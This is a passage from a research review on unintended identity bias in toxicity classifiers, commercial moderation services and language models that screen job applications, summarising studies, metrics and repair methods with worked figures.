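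Zhang and colleagues point out that a useless model can score perfectly on these measures. If it labels every sentence harmless, its false positive rate is zero for every term, and so is the sum.

An unequal error rate also affects people differently depending on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". But if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. Dixon and colleagues therefore call the model's unequal performance "unintended bias" and reserve "unfairness" for its effects on people.

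### Pinned AUC and its flaw

Error rates depend on the threshold, and many websites use the scores to sort comments without setting one. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure that needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss the bias completely. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that gives higher scores to all comments with the word "short", toxic or not, than to those with "tall" or "average". For example, it might give a harmless comment 0.2 with "tall" and 0.6 with "short", and a toxic comment 0.5 with "tall" and 0.9 with "short". It ranks the comments correctly within each group. But the harmless "short" comment scores higher than the toxic "tall" one, so any threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment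 will also flag the harmless one.

The researchers invented the pinned AUC to measure this. They mix comments from one group with an equal number from the whole dataset and calculate the AUC of the mixture.

In their example, the ordinary AUC is 0.93 within each of the three groups, but the pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two. The lower value reveals a problem that doesn't show in the ordinary AUC. Two years later, most of the same researchers described a serious flaw in pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test. The pinned AUC of Perspective's first version then rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for that word, as if the model had become fairer, although nobody had changed it.

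This happens because the pinned AUC averages over every pairing of a toxic comment with a harmless one in the mixture. The bias shows mainly in pairs where the harmless comment mentions the group and the toxic one comes from the wider dataset. These are a quarter of all pairs when half the sentences about each group are toxic, but only about 17 per cent after the deletion, so errors in them count for less. The original results are unaffected because the template test was balanced, but datasets of real comments are almost never balanced in this way.

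### Adding harmless examples

If the skew in the training data caused the errors, reducing it should reduce them. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the most affected terms, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term into line with the share in the whole dataset. They balanced texts of different lengths separately because length was linked to toxicity.

Harmless comments with these words were scarce, so the researchers took the passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were not toxic. To check, they had people label 1,000 of the passages, who found 99.5 per cent of them harmless.

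Any extra data might improve a model, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three models ten times, since the results vary with the random starting point.

| | Original data | Balanced passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
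| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The balanced passages cut the differences in false positives by 29 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, while the random ones made the differences slightly larger. This is strong evidence that the skew helped cause the errors. No comparable experiment exists for Amazon's tool or Google's sentiment analyser.

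The sums of 74.13 and 52.94 are too large for a single model, because a difference between two rates cannot exceed 1 and each sum covers only about 50 terms. Zhang and colleagues give the same results as 7.413 and 5.294, which suggests that the published figures are totals for the ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a term differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 11 after it.

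Most of the difference therefore remained, probably because encyclopaedia articles rarely contain sentences like "I am a gay man", so the new passages taught the model little about how people describe themselves. Ready-made word vectors may also contribute. In a separate experiment on sexist tweets, Zhang and colleagues replaced ordinary word vectors with ones cleaned of gender stereotypes, and the false positive difference between male and female terms fell from 0.147 to 0.049. However, the classifier also became less accurate on the test sentences.

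### From test sentences to real comments

Jigsaw used the balancing method in later versions of Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version with the sixth, separately measuring the different kinds of error that the pinned AUC combines.

Two of these measures, converted here into percentages, are particularly informative. The first is how often a harmless sentence containing the term gets a lower toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group, which should be 100 per cent. The second is how often it gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence about another group, which should be 50 per cent.

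| Term | Below toxic sentences: version 1 | Version 6 | Above other harmless sentences: version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| Gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| Lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Heterosexual | 96% | 100% | 87% | 76% |
| Bisexual | 97% | 99% | 85% | 91% |
| Straight | 100% | 100% | 24% | 33% |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else more than half the time. By the sixth version this was much rarer, although other changes to Perspective may have helped. But harmless sentences with "gay" still scored above other harmless sentences 97 per cent of the time. Results would be much better on a website that deletes only the worst comments, but one that sorts all comments by score would still push those with "gay" towards the toxic end.

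Word counts alone do not explain why "heterosexual" and "bisexual" raised the scores of harmless sentences. Both words were less common in Wikipedia's toxic comments than in its comments overall. The model may have treated them like "homosexual" because the three words have similar vectors. Perspective's own training data may also have been skewed differently from the Wikipedia comments.

Template sentences are short and simple, so the researchers also collected 1.8 million real comments from online forums and had people label their toxicity. For 450,000 of the comments, people also recorded which groups were mentioned. Human labelling catches phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss. About 28 per cent of the comments about gay people were toxic, compared with 23 per cent of those about heterosexual people and 8 per cent of all comments.

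The real comments revealed more bias than the templates had. Comments about black, gay and Jewish people were among the most affected, while comments about men, Christians and Asian people were among the least. This is the best evidence from these studies that the problem extended to Jewish identity, which the 2017 frequencies did not cover.

The sixth version did better than the first on short comments about most groups. It did not improve on those about black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, and its results changed little when the test included comments of all lengths. Most of the examples Jigsaw added were short, so balancing seems to have helped mainly with the groups and comment lengths for which Jigsaw had added data.

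### Swapping one identity for another

Another approach is to require that a comment's score stay the same when someone replaces one identity term with another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call this counterfactual token fairness. They measure violations by the average gap between the score of a comment, f(x), and the scores of its altered versions, f(x′):

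gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

A classifier trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments had a gap of 0.14 on short, harmless comments from another forum. The researchers tried three ways to reduce it:

- Blindness replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder, so the model knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one.
- Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped and the labels unchanged.
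- Logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a swap changes the result.

The penalty applies to z, the sum that the logistic function turns into a score:

total error = ordinary error + λ × |z − z′|

The original model scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. These scores correspond to sums of about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. If λ is 5, that pair adds 39 to the total error, a large penalty that training can reduce by bringing the two scores closer together.

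| Sentence | Original model | Augmentation | Blindness | Logit pairing (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are Jewish" | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Some people are Christian" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Blindness gave the first four sentences equal scores, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag all of them because the placeholder had taken on the average toxicity of the terms it replaced. "Christian" was deliberately left off the list of replaced terms, so its score stayed low, and the gap between "Jewish" and "Christian" grew from 0.24 to 0.45. Guaranteeing equal treatment for listed words can therefore increase inequality between them and unlisted words.

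All three methods left the overall AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. Logit pairing did best in these examples, but its success with "Christian" was not typical. Across all the terms held back from training, the gap on harmless comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that gives them the same score must be wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric. They expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, although a harmless remark about "black power" can become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power". They therefore tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments. This did not solve the problem, because training had made the vectors for the identity terms nearly identical, so the model treated the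 terms alike in toxic comments too.

Logit pairing also made the model miss more toxic comments. Among comments with identity terms, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original model had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned, so these asymmetric insults explain only some of the new misses.

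### Giving some comments more weight

Developers can also correct the skew without adding or altering any comments. Zhang and colleagues give each training example a weight that determines how much its errors count:

weight = share of all comments with this label / share of comments with this identity term that have this label

The weight is 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17, for a toxic comment with "gay" and 0.904/0.426, or about 2.12, for a harmless one. The 498 toxic comments with "gay" then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785, so the toxic share falls from 57.4 to 9.6 per cent, the same as for comments in general. In practice the researchers also took the length of each comment into account.

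On the Wikipedia comments, this reduced the false positive equality difference to 4.798, compared with 5.294 for the added passages and 7.413 for the original model. On the 1.8 million forum comments, the difference fell from 3.088 to 0.085, but the AUC on ordinary comments fell slightly, from 0.928 to 0.922.

The method assumes that, in a world without prejudice, a comment's identity terms would not help predict whether it was toxic. This is a reasonable goal for a classifier, although people on the internet do attack some groups more than others. In the template test on the forum comments, the share of toxic sentences missed fell from 6.8 to 6.1 per cent, even though the method had reduced the weight of those attacks to a sixth. Real attacks are more varied than the templates, so this is only limited evidence that the method doesn't make the model miss more of them.

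Weighting also cannot add sentences that are missing from the training data. If "I am a gay man" never appears in the data, there is no example of it to weight more heavily.

### Why the repairs need a list of words

All these methods require someone to decide first which words or groups to protect. Dixon and colleagues needed a list to choose the extra passages, Garg and colleagues to make the swaps, and Zhang and colleagues to calculate the weights. None of the methods can correct a skew for a term missing from the list, and lists also work badly for ambiguous words such as "black" and "straight".

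Borkan and colleagues' human raters can recognise a group without a fixed set of words, but they still choose from a fixed set of groups, and their work is expensive. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposes a way to train a model without a list of identity terms, by discouraging it from concentrating on a few words. But its test for bias averages results for individual identity terms, so checking whether the method worked still requires a list.

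More advanced models did not remove the problem by themselves. *SS-BERT* (Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner, 2021) tested BERT, a language model whose word vectors depend on the context. After training on toxic comments, BERT still flagged a real comment in which someone wrote "i am a gay man" and invited others to chat. Zhao and colleagues object to making a model ignore identity terms, because these terms help to identify attacks on groups. They instead give the model an estimate of how subjective a comment is, since toxic comments about groups tend to express opinions more than facts. This reduced false positives, but it also relies on a list of 25 terms, and a comment such as "I'm proud to be gay" can be subjective without being toxic.

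Large language models can follow written rules, so people can fix their errors without retraining them. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) presents a method that reduces false positives for particular groups by learning explicit exceptions to a moderation policy, each with limits on when it applies. A person can read and correct these exceptions, unlike the weights of a neural network.

The newest models also do much better on harmless sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four of them in September 2026 with 421 templates (96 harmless), filled in for seven groups. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when the rest of the sentence was identical. The apparent differences in the full test set came mainly from slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which the test includes for only some groups. Jewish people were not among the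 seven groups, so the result does not show how these models treat "I'm a Jew".

The models treated groups less equally when the sentences were hateful. Two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model made this mistake on 30 templates. In 22 of them, it described the sentence about women as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but recognised the same words about others as an attack on a group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex did not close the gap.

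## Moderation services that flag harmless speech and miss hate

A classifier that relies on identity terms to recognise hate flags harmless comments that name a group and misses hateful comments that don't name one. Researchers call these errors over-moderation and under-moderation.

A hypothetical classifier shows how one weight can lead to both flagging harmless speech and missing hate. It starts at −2, adds 2.5 if a comment contains "Jews" and 3 if it contains "vermin", and ignores all other words. The logistic function turns the sum into a score.

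| Comment | Hateful? | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jews are vermin" | Yes | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| "Jews light candles on Friday evening" | No | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "Those people ruin every street they move into" | Yes | −2 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets the first comment right and the other two wrong. No threshold corrects both mistakes, because any threshold low enough to flag the last comment also flags the one about candles.

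The last comment is an example of implicit hate speech, which attacks people through stereotypes, hints or irony instead of slurs and threats.

### Five commercial services

Websites can use a classifier run by a technology company instead of building their own. The website sends in a comment, gets back one or more scores, and decides what to do with them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five such services: Jigsaw's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation. Google's service is part of the same product as the sentiment analyser that scored "I'm a Jew" as negative in 2017, but it rates whether a text is harmful, not whether the writer's feelings are positive.

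The texts came from four datasets. ToxiGen is mostly machine-written statements about social groups, and much of its hate is implicit. SBIC contains real posts with stereotypes. Civil Comments contains long comments and HateXplain contains short posts, both with more explicit hate. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless texts that the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

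| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 13 / 25 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 9 / 53 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 22 / 55 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 32 / 42 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 50 / 22 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 |

The 33 per cent figure for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Hartmann and colleagues also report an accuracy of 70.3 per cent. If half the items were hateful, that accuracy implies that OpenAI missed about 54 per cent of them. The other services' figures for ToxiGen are consistent with each other under the same assumption.

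Most of the services missed a lot of implicit hate, and all five flagged many harmless posts in HateXplain. Amazon and OpenAI did best overall. Perspective came close to Amazon on Civil Comments, but its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset and may have trained Perspective on very similar comments.

Perspective's result on ToxiGen was the most lopsided. It wrongly flagged only 1.2 per cent of the harmless items but missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones. The threshold partly explains this. Perspective's AUC was 0.83, so a hateful item usually scored higher than a harmless one, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also raised more false alarms. Google's AUC was only 0.65, so no threshold would have given good results.

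Google's service did especially badly on texts about Jews. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless items about them, and the service flagged 385 of the 400. Even if it caught all the hateful items, it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, or 92.5 per cent. A website that deleted whatever the service flagged would have removed almost everything in this test that mentioned Jews, friendly or hostile. Its pinned AUC for these items was 0.49, about the same as guessing, while OpenAI's was 0.86. (The flaw in pinned AUC matters less here, because the researchers balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group.)

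### Which words caused the errors

The researchers tested whether identity terms were responsible by swapping them. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from real posts in HateXplain. One sentence in each pair named a minority, and the other named the corresponding majority.

difference = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

A negative difference means the minority term raised the score. The average for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", probably because people use "gay" as an insult much more often. A difference of 0.24 can move a harmless comment from 0.30 to 0.54, over a threshold of 0.5.

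Amazon's service had the largest penalties for Jewish and Muslim terms, though it was one of the two best overall. These penalties disappeared in hateful sentences, where the score was already high and one more word could not raise it much. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, which makes hate against them easier to miss. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the services' training data contained too few examples of such hate.

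Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping in terms for Muslims did not raise its scores much. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have raised them instead.

The researchers also used SHAP, a method that hides combinations of words in a text to calculate how much each word contributed to the score. "Gay" was among the five words that contributed most to false positives for four of the five services, in at least one of the two datasets. For the fifth, Amazon's, "homosexuality" was in the top five. "Jews" was in the top five for OpenAI. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. When the services missed hate, words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" often helped lower the score. The researchers applied SHAP only to errors, so they did not measure how often the same words led to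 correct answers.

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed. Neutral sentences that scored high only because they contained an identity term made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's false positives but 6 per cent of Perspective's. This fits with Jigsaw's efforts to add harmless examples to Perspective's training data. Depending on the service, 19 to 28 per cent of the missed texts were implicit hate, and another 8 to 15 per cent used an unfamiliar name for the targeted group.

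The two readers judged that 7 to 12 per cent of the missed texts were not hateful, and were unsure about another 12 to 18 per cent. The published rates of missed hate may therefore be somewhat too high.

### What has happened to the services since 2024

Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2024, and the services' error rates may have changed since. Microsoft says it deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement grades the severity of harmful content and supports several languages, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language V2 API* lists a second version of the text moderation model, but customers who do not choose a version still get the first. Amazon still offers toxicity detection, according to AWS's *DetectToxicContent*, but has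 closed some other Comprehend functions to new customers. Perspective will shut down at the end of 2026.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found similar errors in AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming platform Twitch. They tested it in December 2024 and January 2025 by sending messages to channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod blocked 22 per cent of hateful messages overall, but only 6 to 7 per cent of those in two datasets of implicit hate.

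The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, and it blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with sensitive words that are not slurs. Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. The sentences covered only 20 sensitive words and phrases, so the percentages could be quite different with others. Some small changes, such as altered spelling, also made AutoMod easy to evade, reducing its detection of sensitive words from 100 to 4 per cent.

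Human moderators can correct some of these errors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language it tested, full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up much of the hate. But when the classifiers ranked posts by score, they placed hateful posts near the top. In the paper's simulation, moderators who used these rankings could prevent most engagement with hate for less than the maximum fines that platforms face. They are less likely to catch implicit hate that receives a low score, because those posts come last in the queue. Moderators may also trust high scores too readily and delete harmless posts.

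### When the meaning depends on the speaker

Some comments are hard to judge without knowing who wrote them. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, discuss mock impoliteness, which LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. If a classifier treats playful insults between drag queens as real ones, a website that relies on the classifier may silence some of the people its moderation is meant to protect.

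Dialect can have a similar effect, which Maarten Sap and co-authors (2019) studied in African American English. Hartmann and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that features of the dialect are more strongly correlated with hate speech than features of the English that white Americans typically use. Human raters' stereotypes can contribute to the problem by affecting the labels from which classifiers learn. Where this label bias is the cause, adding harmless comments in the dialect to the training data would do little good if the same raters labelled them.

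Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, cites a test of how well Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, handles reclaimed slurs. Detoxify's F1 score was 0.25 when the writer belonged to the targeted group and 0.59 when the writer did not.

One possible solution is to ask members of the group to label the posts. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, where "IYKYK" stands for "if you know, you know". They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Six to nine people from the relevant group labelled the posts for each word.

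The readers often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A value of 0.80 counts as high. Alpha was between 0.19 and 0.33 on whether a word was derogatory, and between 0.05 and 0.18 on what kind of reclaiming was involved, if any. One reader took a post's mention of a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another took it as nonsense.

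The raters also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author was an outsider. The researchers compared Perspective's score for attacks on identity with the share of raters who said yes.

| Word | Average gap if the author is in the group | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
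| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to those the raters wanted for outsiders than to those they wanted for Black speakers. No post containing the word scored below 0.40, so a Black person who used it in a friendly way would have received a high score. There was little difference for the other two words.

The comparison assumes that a score of 0.7 means 70 per cent of people would object. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Perspective does not work this way. The size of the gaps is therefore not very meaningful. The sample was also small, and the raters came from networks of people who work in AI. But even these raters, who had much in common, could not agree on the right labels. A classifier trained on the majority's view will give labels that many members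 of the group disagree with.

### Whether language models have removed the fault

Language models can use the rest of a post to work out how the writer means a slur. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well eight systems do this on the same 300 posts. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). The researchers compared each system's verdict, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the raters' majority view. Where a moderation system could only flag or score a post, they converted the result into one of these verdicts.

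The results were poor, with Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59 per cent of the posts used the word in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the researchers gave them detailed definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

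WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to screen chatbot conversations, so it may do better there, but a website that used it on posts like these would have suppressed them all.

Adding definitions helped some systems but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. It raised ShieldGemma's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly by making the model more lenient. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the improvement came with a greater risk of missing real abuse.

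The systems agreed with the raters most on "bitch" and least on the n-word. Chance and Chang conclude that moderation systems do worst on language reclaimed in Black communities, but the pattern may also be due to disagreement among the raters. When raters judged simply whether a use was reclaimed, their agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the n-word. If raters agree no more than they would by chance, even an excellent system cannot reliably match their majority. The test therefore can't show how much of the low agreement on the n-word is due to the systems.

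GPT-4o and the other general-purpose models in this test are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The newer models tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* seem largely free of the fault that caused the high score for "I am a gay man", but they still have trouble with reclaimed slurs.

A better model cannot fully solve this problem, because a short post often does not reveal who wrote it. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that predicts from a post and the user's profile whether the writer is LGBTQ, then uses the prediction to interpret slurs. On Italian and Spanish posts, it did no better than a strong classifier without this step. Such a system also requires a platform to infer its users' sexual orientation, which many would want to keep private.

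Platforms do not always use the best models available. Shukla and colleagues found that leading language models did better than AutoMod when given Twitch's guidelines. But live chat requires almost immediate decisions, and a platform with millions of messages to check may prefer a faster and cheaper classifier.

### How Perspective's errors reached other systems

In 2021 Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Websites used it to moderate comments, and researchers could use it for free. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it.

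| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing it or comparing other classifiers with it | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective or its use | 18 |

Developers filter training text to stop a language model from learning abuse. They score each text with a classifier and drop those it labels toxic, which also removes harmless texts that it mislabels.

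In a hypothetical collection of a million harmless texts, 10,000 mention gay people. If a filter wrongly drops 20 per cent of those 10,000 and 2 per cent of the rest, it removes 2,000 harmless texts that mention gay people, and the share of such texts in the collection falls from 1 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. A model trained on the remaining texts has fewer examples of people discussing gay life without hostility. According to research that the review cites, real filters have disproportionately removed African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. This can leave models worse at understanding and using the language of those communities.

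Researchers also used Perspective to score the toxicity of text written by language models. If Perspective gives a high score to a harmless sentence about gay people, a developer can improve a model's results by making it avoid the subject. Developers can't detect this problem from the scores if Perspective also filtered the training text, because the model learned from text that Perspective had already scored as acceptable. Some researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores, then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective.

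The review does not measure how much this affected any particular chatbot. It relies on reports from developers, including Google and DeepMind, that they filtered text this way, and on known errors in Perspective's scores. Some filtering is useful, because a model trained on unfiltered text will learn more abuse.

Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and Jigsaw did not give each version a number that researchers could cite. The review describes how Pozzobon and co-authors rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 openings no longer counted as toxic and 232 newly did, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49 per cent. The researchers also rescored a separate comparison of 37 language models, and the ranking changed. A language model could therefore appear less toxic than an older one only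 because Perspective had changed between the two evaluations.

Perspective will remain available until 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it is closing the service because more capable AI has reduced demand for a separate tool and because it wants to work on other problems. It offers users no direct help with switching to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat studies that need new Perspective scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can keep studying Perspective's errors, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models.

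The replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify learned from Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service, which is free like Perspective, is accessed through a model name that always points to the latest version, so OpenAI can change the scores without changing the name.

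## Language models that read résumés: whom they favour

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to screen job applications. They give it an instruction in ordinary language, a job advertisement and a résumé, and it returns a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Unlike Amazon's recruiting tool, such a model has not learned from the employer's past applicants, so any bias it shows must have other sources.

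A language model that reads résumés is first trained on general text, from which it can learn the same associations between groups and jobs that word vectors do. Developers then train it to follow instructions by showing it examples of good answers, having people or other models compare the answers it gives, and adjusting its weights so that it gives the preferred kind more often. If the people comparing answers mark down those that look prejudiced, the model may lose a bias, lose it only on the kinds of question that came up in training, or start to favour the group it used to disadvantage. The wording of the employer's instruction can also affect the result.

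### Paired tests and the human baseline

Researchers look for these biases with paired tests. They make two versions of an application that differ only in a cue to the applicant's identity, usually the name, and compare the outcomes. A consistent difference across many pairs must be due to the cue.

Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on AI. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes how, about twenty years earlier, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with made-up résumés. Applicants with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50 per cent more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal.

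In the largest test of this kind, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, with four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, so applicants with white names were about 9 per cent more likely to hear back. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

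Men and women heard back equally often on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. Kline and colleagues also found no significant penalty for belonging to an LGBTQ club, although that estimate is less precise.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* points out that a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race and sex. A paired test therefore measures the response to the name and everything it suggests.

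### Yes-or-no decisions by fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of recruiters. They took 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. Each pair had one Black and one white name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The researchers also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models.

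Only pairs in which the two applicants get different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

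The gap is almost the same size as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, but GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of all applicants, far more than any real employer would interview. Its bias raised Black applicants' chance of rejection to about 10 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for white applicants.

The table shows eight of the models. Each entry gives the favoured group and the gap in percentage points, or "none" if the gap was not statistically significant.

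| Model | Released | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | None | Women, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None | None |
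| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models were tested. Ten of the 12 newer models in the comparison of men and women favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28 per cent of the women and 22 per cent of the men. That gap is large relative to the model's overall acceptance rate of about a quarter.

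An applicant could still lose an interview because of a name, even though the average gap was about zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white applicant in 871 of its 1,775 pairs and the Black applicant in 904, so they almost cancelled out. Some of the differences may be random, because a model's answers can vary slightly even when it is set to give the most likely one.

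### Did later training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo picked up a preference for white names from the text it was first trained on. They suggest that developers' later training then pushed newer models the other way, and that better training has since brought some of them close to neutral. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they also suspect that training intended to correct bias is the cause.

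This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because Gao and colleagues did not test it directly by comparing the same model before and after the later training. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through instruction training, so the explanation holds only if developers changed how they did that training. It was also the only 2023 model tested, so its results are not enough to conclude that its whole generation favoured white names.

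A model's size may also affect which names it favours. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which the same company released four months later, had no significant gap.

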